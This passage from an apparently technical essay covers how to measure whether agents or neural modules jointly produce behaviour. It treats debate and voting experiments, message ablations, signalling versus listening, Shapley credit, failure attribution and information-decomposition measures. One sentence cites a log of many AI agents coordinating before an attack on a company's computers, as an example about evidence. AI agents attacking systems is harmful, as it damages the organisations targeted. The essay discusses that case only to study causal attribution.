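These benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, which leave little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested 260 combinations of models, team structures and longer tasks that require tools. The effect of adding agents varied enormously:

| Task | One agent | Agents that don't communicate | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% |
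| Planning in a Minecraft-based game | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Working in a computer terminal | 34% | 35% | 28% |

In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while others study the news or a merger's effect on operations. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the object. A team assigned separate agents to the recipe and the inventory, although neither task needed its own agent.

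Even the large gain in finance is only partly evidence of interaction, because agents that did not communicate achieved about 70% of it. The study joined these agents' outputs together without a vote, so the table contains no voting baseline. The study also matched the maximum number of working steps rather than the number of tokens, and reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent, so some of the remaining gain could come from this extra computation.

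### When each agent knows something different

Communication should matter most when no agent has all the evidence. To create this situation, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama-3.1-8B a choice between four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. The table gives the results over 200 questions.

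| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Vote among five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 answers from partial evidence | 1.0% |
| Debate among agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Same debate, but with messages from other questions | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25% |

More votes made the result worse because the shared evidence misled every agent in the same direction. Debate scored 17 percentage points higher than the vote over 30 answers, even though the vote used nearly as many tokens. By the usual comparisons, interaction clearly helped.

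In the control, agents did better with messages unrelated to the question than with their peers' real messages, so the benefit of debate over voting need not come from pooling evidence. All five agents mentioned all their private criteria on only 6% of questions. The real messages seem mainly to have confirmed shared mistakes. When an agent and its four peers had all chosen the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer 4% of the time after reading their real messages, but 63% of the time after reading unrelated ones.

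The control is imperfect because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate and the same four names appeared in every question. The model is also small. GPT-4.1 agents in the evacuation task and others like it improved more through discussion but also remained far below agents that had all the facts.

### Deleting, shuffling and replacing messages

Replacing agents' messages with messages from other questions ablates communication, and the choice of replacement matters as much as it does when ablating attention heads.

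| Intervention | What it removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the message | The content and the fact that a message arrived | The receiver may fail because the situation is unfamiliar |
| Shuffle messages between questions | Any connection with the current question | The receiver may act on irrelevant content |
| Insert neutral text of the same length | The argument and the peer's position | The text may still affect the receiver |
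| Keep the peer's answer but delete its reasons | The argument only | The answer alone may be enough to persuade |

Qian measured the effect of a peer's argument by comparing it with neutral filler text. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions that have no right answer. After consecutive replies that expressed mild disagreement, both models in this test, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, endorsed their own earlier position less strongly if they had read a peer's argument than if they had read filler. The effect was larger for Qwen3.8-27B. But across the discussions as a whole, the models' final answers matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Recording only final answers would have missed most of the influence, just as measuring only accuracy can miss a change in a model's logits.

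The models' reported agreement was a poor guide to their positions. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, when instructed to be friendly, compared with 10% to 19% when instructed to be hostile. Their answers to the original questions rarely changed in either case.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, had already found an extreme version of this gap in small neural networks, where an information measure and an intervention led to opposite conclusions about whether agents communicate. They distinguish signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from listening, in which messages change what the receiver does.

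Two agents played a simple game in which each chose an action and a table determined both rewards. The table changed at random every round, and both agents could see it. Before acting, each sent the other a symbol. The researchers measured signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. For games with two actions per player, the results were:

| Training | Mutual information |
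|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 |
| Random symbols replace all messages before they arrive | 0.20 |
| No training of the part that writes messages | 0.17 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 |

The agents' messages predicted their actions, and a plot of their behaviour looked like communication, but the messages were just as informative when none of them reached the other agent. This was because the network used the same layers to prepare both the action and the message, and training arranged the activity in those layers according to the action the agent was about to take. Even an untrained message output therefore contained some information about that action.

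Lowe and colleagues measured listening by changing the message while keeping the receiver's view of the game fixed, then calculating how much the receiver's action depended on the message. This quantity is the interventional information flow from the message to the action, and it is zero if every message leads to the same behaviour. Changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of games with two actions and in almost all games with eight. The receiver could already predict its opponent's action from the table of rewards, so the message added no information.

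Observation can also miss a receiver's use of messages. Suppose a sender truthfully announces its action, and the receiver's best response is to copy that action in half of the games and do the opposite in the other half. The receiver uses every message, but across all games its action is independent of the messages. This is XOR again, with the message and the type of game as the two inputs. The message's influence can be detected by holding the game fixed.

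Lowe and colleagues warn against testing communication only by setting messages to zero after training. A network may fail on such unfamiliar input even if the messages never contained anything useful, which is the problem of spoofing. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that signalling without listening is common, and language models differ greatly from the small networks they studied. But Riedl's information tests also rely on observation, so a positive result does not show that one agent influenced another.

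### Removing or swapping an agent

An experimenter can also remove a whole agent instead of interfering with its messages. The example of the three voters from the beginning shows why the result of removing an agent depends on which others are present. A coin toss breaks ties when there are two agents and decides the answer when there are none.

| Number of agents voting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
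| Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 70% | 78.4% |

Removing an agent from the full group lowers accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, but removing one from a group of two does not change it. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all orders of joining, is (20 + 0 + 8.4)/3 = 9.5 points for each agent. It divides the credit fairly among equal agents, but all these numbers would be the same whether the agents shared one conversation or had never been connected.

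Removing an agent also changes the group's size, its computing budget and the chance of a tie. Replacing the agent with another avoids this. For example, one can use a copy that lacks the agent's private information to test whether that information matters, or put a different model in the same role to test whether the agent's ability matters.

The remaining agents may also adapt, much as later layers do after an ablation. If a group loses its fact-checker, the others may start checking facts, and the group's score hardly changes even though the fact-checker had been doing all the checking. Rerunning the whole task measures the total effect, including such adjustments. Keeping the other agents' recorded messages and repeating only the final decision would isolate the direct effect, but those messages may include responses to the removed agent.

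The output of language models is usually partly random, so two runs of the same group can end differently even when nothing is removed. Each combination of agents therefore needs many runs. With ten agents, running each combination 20 times would mean completing the task more than 20,000 times.

### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

When a group fails, developers often have only the log of one run and want to know which agent caused the failure. The responsible agent is naturally defined as the one whose mistake, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. For Who&When, a 2025 dataset, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automatic method in the accompanying study identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in only 14.2%.

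Some failures have no single responsible agent. If two agents each make a mistake that is enough to ruin the result, correcting only one still leaves the result wrong, so neither agent counts as responsible by this definition. The group recovers only if both mistakes are corrected. A dataset that names one agent per failure cannot represent this case.

Estimates from logs can also overstate how much errors matter. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* estimated from logs that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. But the multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

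A log of hundreds of agents exchanging messages and files before an attack on a company's computers is strong evidence of shared activity, but the log alone cannot establish that the attack was irreducibly collective. That would require comparing the group with the same number of agents, given the same computing budget but no way to communicate.

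## Where the measures agree and disagree

The six toy systems are small enough to compare the measures directly. In this table, synergy and redundancy are in bits and are calculated using MMI. Both interaction effects are calculated with removed modules set to 0, but one uses accuracy as the outcome and the other uses the output itself, averaged over all inputs. The last column shows the amounts of redundant and joint control over the output in Jansma's causal decomposition.

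| System | Synergy | Redundancy | Interaction effect on accuracy | Interaction effect on output | Redundant, joint control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Duplicate | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.311 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.311 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0, 1 |

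None of the measures detects joint processing in copy. Synergy and the interaction effect on accuracy also agree more than they appear to in the table. Synergy minus redundancy is 0 for copy, −1 for duplicate, 0.5 for sum and 1 for XOR, and the interaction effect on accuracy is exactly half of each value. For AND, the interaction effect is not exactly half, but it has the same sign. This agreement does not hold if removed modules output 1, because the interaction effect for duplicate then changes sign.

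### AND, OR and the plain sum

AND and OR gates have identical information decompositions but opposite interaction effects. The two gates differ only in which value is called 0. That choice affects the result of an ablation that sets modules to 0, but it doesn't affect mutual information.

This may look like a difference between observing and intervening, but some observational measures also separate the two gates. Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, applies Möbius inversion to the logarithms of observed probabilities. For A, B and Y, the result is

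$$\log_2\frac{p(1,1,1)\,p(1,0,0)\,p(0,1,0)\,p(0,0,1)}{p(0,0,0)\,p(1,1,0)\,p(1,0,1)\,p(0,1,1)}$$

where the three numbers are the states of A, B and Y. Each gate permits four combinations and forbids the other four. Suppose each permitted combination has probability *q*, and each forbidden one has a tiny probability ε, which keeps the logarithm finite. The formula then gives +2 log₂(*q*/ε) for AND, −2 log₂(*q*/ε) for OR and −4 log₂(*q*/ε) for XOR. These values have the same signs and proportions as the interaction effects on the output in the table.

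Jansma shows that such terms together identify all six two-input logic gates, which mutual information cannot do. The terms need a reference state, because each one holds all variables outside it at 0, and holding them at 1 gives different terms. The reference state therefore separates AND from OR, with or without interventions.

The sum system has 1 bit of synergy under MMI, but its interaction effect is zero on the output and +0.25 on accuracy. MMI tends to give high values, but synergistic disclosure, another measure Riedl and Rosas describe, also gives 1 bit here. It measures how much someone could reveal about Y without revealing anything about A alone or B alone. In the sum system, one can announce whether A and B differ. If they differ, Y must be 1, and if they don't, Y is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the announcement reduces the uncertainty about Y from 1.5 bits to 0.5. For AND,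 the same announcement provides only 0.311 bits, compared with 0.5 bits of synergy under MMI.

The sum's synergy is therefore not an artefact of MMI, although neither module changes what the other adds to the total. The interaction effect on accuracy comes from the scoring, which counts only exact totals as correct. Removing one module makes half the answers wrong, but removing the other as well makes only another quarter wrong.

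Jansma's decomposition classifies control in the sum as half redundant and half joint because of its minimum rule. The same effect appears in one of Jansma's less artificial examples, where two chemicals each turn into a product, one at a rate of 10 and the other at a rate of 1, and can also react with each other to form more of it. Without the joint reaction, doubling the first chemical raises the product by 10/11, doubling the second raises it by 1/11, and doubling both raises it by 11/11. The minimum rule still classifies 1/11 as redundant and 1/11 as joint, even though the contributions only add.

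### Sources of disagreement

The inputs can change the results even when the mechanism stays the same. If the inputs of XOR are each 1 only one time in ten, 0.47 of the modules' 0.68 bits of information are still synergistic. But the interaction effect on accuracy drops from +0.5 to +0.02, because setting a module to 0 rarely changes anything. Jansma found a similar dependence in a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state is the XOR of its two neighbours. Control over the cell is entirely joint if the neighbours are random, but entirely redundant if all cells are normally 0, because either neighbour can then switch the cell on.

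Interaction effects also depend on the scale of the outcome. Suppose two attention heads each add 2 to the right answer's logit relative to the only alternative. With both heads removed, the difference between the logits might be 0 or −4:

| Logit difference with both heads removed | Probability of the right answer with no head, one head, both heads | Interaction effect on probability |
|---|---|---|
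| 0 | 50%, 88%, 98% | −0.28 |
| −4 | 2%, 12%, 50% | +0.28 |

On the logit scale, the interaction effect is zero for both an easy prompt and a hard one. On the probability scale, the same heads seem to back each other up on the easy prompt and work together on the hard one. Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't change when outcomes are relabelled one-to-one, but it does change if the new scale merges different outcomes, as accuracy does.

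Information measures also need no replacement value, but they do need a definition of redundancy. For the sum, MMI and BROJA give 1 bit of synergy, while the shared-exclusion measure gives 0.415. Definitions also differ in whether independent modules can be redundant. In AND, A and B are independent, but MMI assigns them 0.311 bits of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas distinguish this mechanistic redundancy, which comes from the rule that links the modules to the target, from source redundancy, which comes from correlations between the modules. Two near-copies of a neuron have source redundancy, but MMI redundancy can be high without it, so a high value alone doesn't show that a network contains copies.

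Different measures can also miss the same interaction. Suppose Y is 1 when an odd number of three modules output 1. Every pair then has zero synergy about Y. Every pair's Shapley interaction index is also zero if all three modules start at 1, removing a module sets its output to 0, and the outcome is Y. This agreement is weak evidence that the modules do not act jointly, because both methods measure only pairwise interactions.

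Finally, the measures can disagree because modules can adapt when others are removed. Suppose A passes a coin toss on to the output, and B outputs 0 unless A is removed, in which case B does what A did. In the intact system, B never varies and so carries no information, which makes the decomposition the same as for copy. But removing either module alone has no effect on accuracy, while removing both lowers it to 50%. The interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, as in duplicate. Observing the intact system cannot reveal a backup that is inactive until another module is removed.

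### Comparing measures of integrated information

Neuroscientists have run into similar problems with measures of whole systems. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, centers on a quantity called Φ, which is how much more information a system generates than its parts do as it moves from one state to the next. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate Φ, and they also use these measures to study complex systems without making claims about consciousness.

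In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six of the measures on the same simulated networks. Each node's next state was a weighted sum of the current states plus random noise. The smallest network had two nodes, each influencing itself and the other with a weight of 0.4. They then made the noise in the two nodes more and more alike. In the limit, each node becomes a copy of the other, so they argue that a good measure should fall to zero.

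| Measure | What it measures | Result as the noise becomes identical |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Predictive information lost by splitting the system into parts | Falls below zero |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Grows without limit |
| Integrated synergy | Synergistic information that the parts carry about the future | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based Φ | Information lost when a decoder ignores the links between the parts | Falls to zero |
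| Geometric Φ | Distance from the closest model without links between the parts | Doesn't change |
| Causal density | Average transfer entropy between the parts | Falls to zero |

Whole-minus-sum Φ has the formula

$$\Phi = I(A_t,B_t;\,A_{t+1},B_{t+1}) - I(A_t;A_{t+1}) - I(B_t;B_{t+1})$$

Whole-minus-sum integrated information is 0.12 bits in this network when the noise is independent. It becomes negative once the correlation between the nodes' noise exceeds about 0.15, and approaches −0.74 bits as the noise becomes identical. In that limit, each node predicts its own future as well as the whole system predicts its own, so the formula subtracts 0.74 bits twice from a total of 0.74 bits.

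The measures agreed better when Mediano and colleagues used them to rank six networks of eight nodes. The fully connected network came last on all six measures, and a one-way ring came first on four. On the other two, stochastic interaction and causal density, the ring came second to a network that earlier researchers had optimised for high Φ. However, these rankings did not match those from a common index of structural complexity, on which the ring came last.

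Even the direction of an effect varied between networks. As shared noise increased, decoder-based Φ fell in the two-node network but rose in random networks, while integrated synergy fell in the two-node network but rose slightly in the network optimised for Φ. Mediano and colleagues conclude that no two measures agreed in every analysis. They consider integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density the most promising, and call whole-minus-sum Φ erratic.

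These comparisons probably understate the disagreement. Mediano and colleagues split every network in half, using the split that gave the lowest value, to isolate the effect of the formulas, but the original proposals don't all split systems in the same way. All the simulated networks were also linear, so their nodes' contributions only added together, and the results don't show how the measures would compare on systems that compute something like XOR.

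One response is to set stricter requirements. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified possible measures by how they split the system, which probability distributions they compare and how they compare them. Only a handful of the several hundred combinations had a minimum set of desirable properties. The current theory's version of Φ can be computed only for very small systems, so it can't serve as a standard for larger ones. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, pointed out that nobody had shown that the practical substitutes measure the same thing.

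Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* that each measure combines different terms of ΦID, so the measures are not rough versions of one quantity. The first three systems in this table are their examples, and all three have the same whole-minus-sum Φ. The other two come from the earlier discussion of attention heads. The last column gives the Syn→Syn score under MMI.

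| System | What happens at the next step | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Syn→Syn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | B takes over A's bit, and A is a new coin toss | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | A becomes A XOR B, and B is a new coin toss | 1 | 0 |
| Shared parity | A and B are new coin tosses, but they differ only if they differed before | 1 | 1 |
| Shared bit | A and B are copies of one coin toss, and both keep it | −1 | 0 |
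| Separate bits | A and B are independent coin tosses, and each keeps its own | 0 | 2 |

The two scores agree only on shared parity. In the transfer system, Φ is positive even though one module only passes a bit to the other. In the last system, the two modules are unrelated. Φ is correctly zero there, but the MMI synergy is the highest in the table. Neither score is a general test for joint processing, and any report of a positive value must explain which terms produced it.

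### Should claims of emergence rest on information decomposition?

Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Researchers now use "synergy" for interactions between attention heads, for the advantage of a team over one agent and for successful collaboration between people and AI. Without a common criterion, Riedl and Rosas say, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. They reply to four objections:

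| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Simpler measures are useful and easier to compute. | Researchers should keep using them, but need the decomposition to understand what they capture and what they confuse. |
| O-information or integrated information would work as well. | These are practical summaries, but a precise claim still has to distinguish synergy from redundancy. |
| Other frameworks already study interactions among many parts. | They describe the structure of interactions or test whether pairs can explain it, but don't classify the information that parts carry about a target. |
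| Neural networks, groups of agents and human-AI teams are too different to compare. | Their mechanisms differ, but whether the same informational patterns occur in all of them is an empirical question. |

In their replies to the first two objections, Riedl and Rosas concede much of the practical case. They don't require anyone to calculate a full decomposition, and treat it mainly as a vocabulary for interpreting other evidence. For example, they use it to interpret a human-AI experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people who had help from an AI improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that the AI's own information could not explain this gain. On questions that were also hard for people working alone, they say, redundancy must be close to zero as well, so what remains is almost entirely synergy.

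That argument equates failing to answer a question with having no information about it. An AI that uses the right method but makes an arithmetic mistake may still supply most of the solution. Riedl and Rosas also report that people's skill and the difficulty of the questions combined additively in this experiment. They see no conflict between this and synergy, and the sum system shows that they are right. But readers who take "synergy" to mean that the partners change each other's effects will misunderstand the result.

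A more basic difficulty is that the criterion's result can depend on how redundancy is defined. If the target consists of two independent bits, one from each module, synergy is positive under MMI and zero under BROJA. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking the result with a second definition from a different family.

The criterion also gives questionable results in two simple cases. In the first, three agents vote at random without communicating. Under MMI, half a bit of information about the majority decision is available only from all three votes together, so there is synergy about the outcome even though no agent has affected another. In the second, two agents succeed only if they choose the same one of two doors. They exchange messages, agree on a random door each time and always succeed. Success never varies, so nothing can carry information about it. If the target is instead the door they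 choose, each agent's choice reveals it completely, so the information is redundant. The criterion therefore doesn't classify the behaviour as emergent with either target, even though success would drop to 50% without the messages.

In their guidelines, Riedl and Rosas address the voting case by asking researchers to show that a finding comes from interaction and not, for example, from shared cues. The case of the two doors is harder to accommodate, because the system plainly depends on communication but lacks a necessary condition for emergence. One could decide that such coordination isn't emergence, but then emergence and joint production are different, and a test for one doesn't show whether the other is present.

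The case for interventions starts from this gap. Jansma argues that causal claims need interventions, which applies to the agents that Lowe and colleagues studied, whose messages predicted their own actions but almost never influenced the receiver. Riedl and Rosas don't dispute this. In their guidelines, they warn that synergy in observed data doesn't establish synergy under intervention, and that complex joint behaviour doesn't prove a complex joint mechanism. They rank evidence from detecting synergy, through locating it and identifying its causes, to controlling and predicting it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether detection is enough to support a claim of emergence.

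Many practical questions require neither a decomposition nor a full set of joint ablations. An engineer who wants to remove one attention head can measure the damage directly, and a developer choosing between a team and a single agent can compare them with equal budgets. Measuring synergy would be worth the extra effort only if it improved on these simple tests, and the lesion studies have not yet shown that it does.

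Observation is useful for deciding where to intervene. When Venkatesh and colleagues pruned small networks, for example, information flow in the first layer loosely predicted which cuts would matter. Observation also avoids the unnatural states that ablations can create. But a claim that modules jointly produce a behaviour concerns what would happen if some of them were missing or different, so testing it requires an intervention.

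### A sequence of tests

Researchers should choose tests based on what they mean by "no module does it alone." Whatever they mean, they should choose the modules, the target and the inputs before looking at the results. Riedl and Rosas also recommend checking that the software gives the right answers for simple systems, including the two-bit target on which MMI and BROJA disagree.

| Reading | Test | Result in favour | Common mistake |
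|---|---|---|---|
| No single module's state predicts the behaviour | Measure each module's information about the target, then that of several modules together | No module beats a version with shuffled targets, but the group does | Too few samples make the group look informative |
| No single module suffices | Remove all modules but one, and repeat for each module | Each module alone does no better than none | An unnatural replacement value disables a module that would suffice |
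| Every module is necessary | Remove each module from the intact system | Every removal destroys the behaviour | Replacement values cause the damage themselves |

The information test is a sensible start because it requires no changes to the system. If the modules fail it because each predicts part of the behaviour, there may still be synergy. In a system with two modules, one can check whether

$$I(A,B;Y) > I(A;Y) + I(B;Y)$$

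If two inputs together give more information about the target than the sum of what each gives alone, synergy is positive under every definition without negative parts. The difference is 0.189 bits for AND, 0.5 for the sum and 1 for XOR. It is not positive for the two-bit target, as expected, since the definitions disagree on that case. A negative difference doesn't rule out synergy, because redundancy may outweigh it.

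The two removal tests should use several replacement values and more than one kind of input. With *n* modules, each test takes *n* ablations per input and replacement value, or 144 for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Testing every pair takes another 10,296, so it makes sense to start with pairs that the earlier results leave unexplained. If a module predicts the behaviour but removing it has no effect, the next step is to remove it together with likely backups and check whether other modules change their output. If a module predicts nothing but removing it changes the behaviour, it may be one input of an XOR. Setting it to different values while holding a suspected partner fixed can reveal the dependence.

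For agents, the test of sufficiency needs two versions. In the first, each agent works alone with only its own information. In the second, it still works alone but receives everything the group knows and the group's entire computing budget. If an agent fails in the first version but succeeds in the second, the group was needed only because its information was divided. To test whether communication matters, researchers can keep all the agents but replace their messages, then compare the result with a vote. If only a log of the conversation survives, researchers can't perform any of these interventions, and the evidence can support only the first reading.
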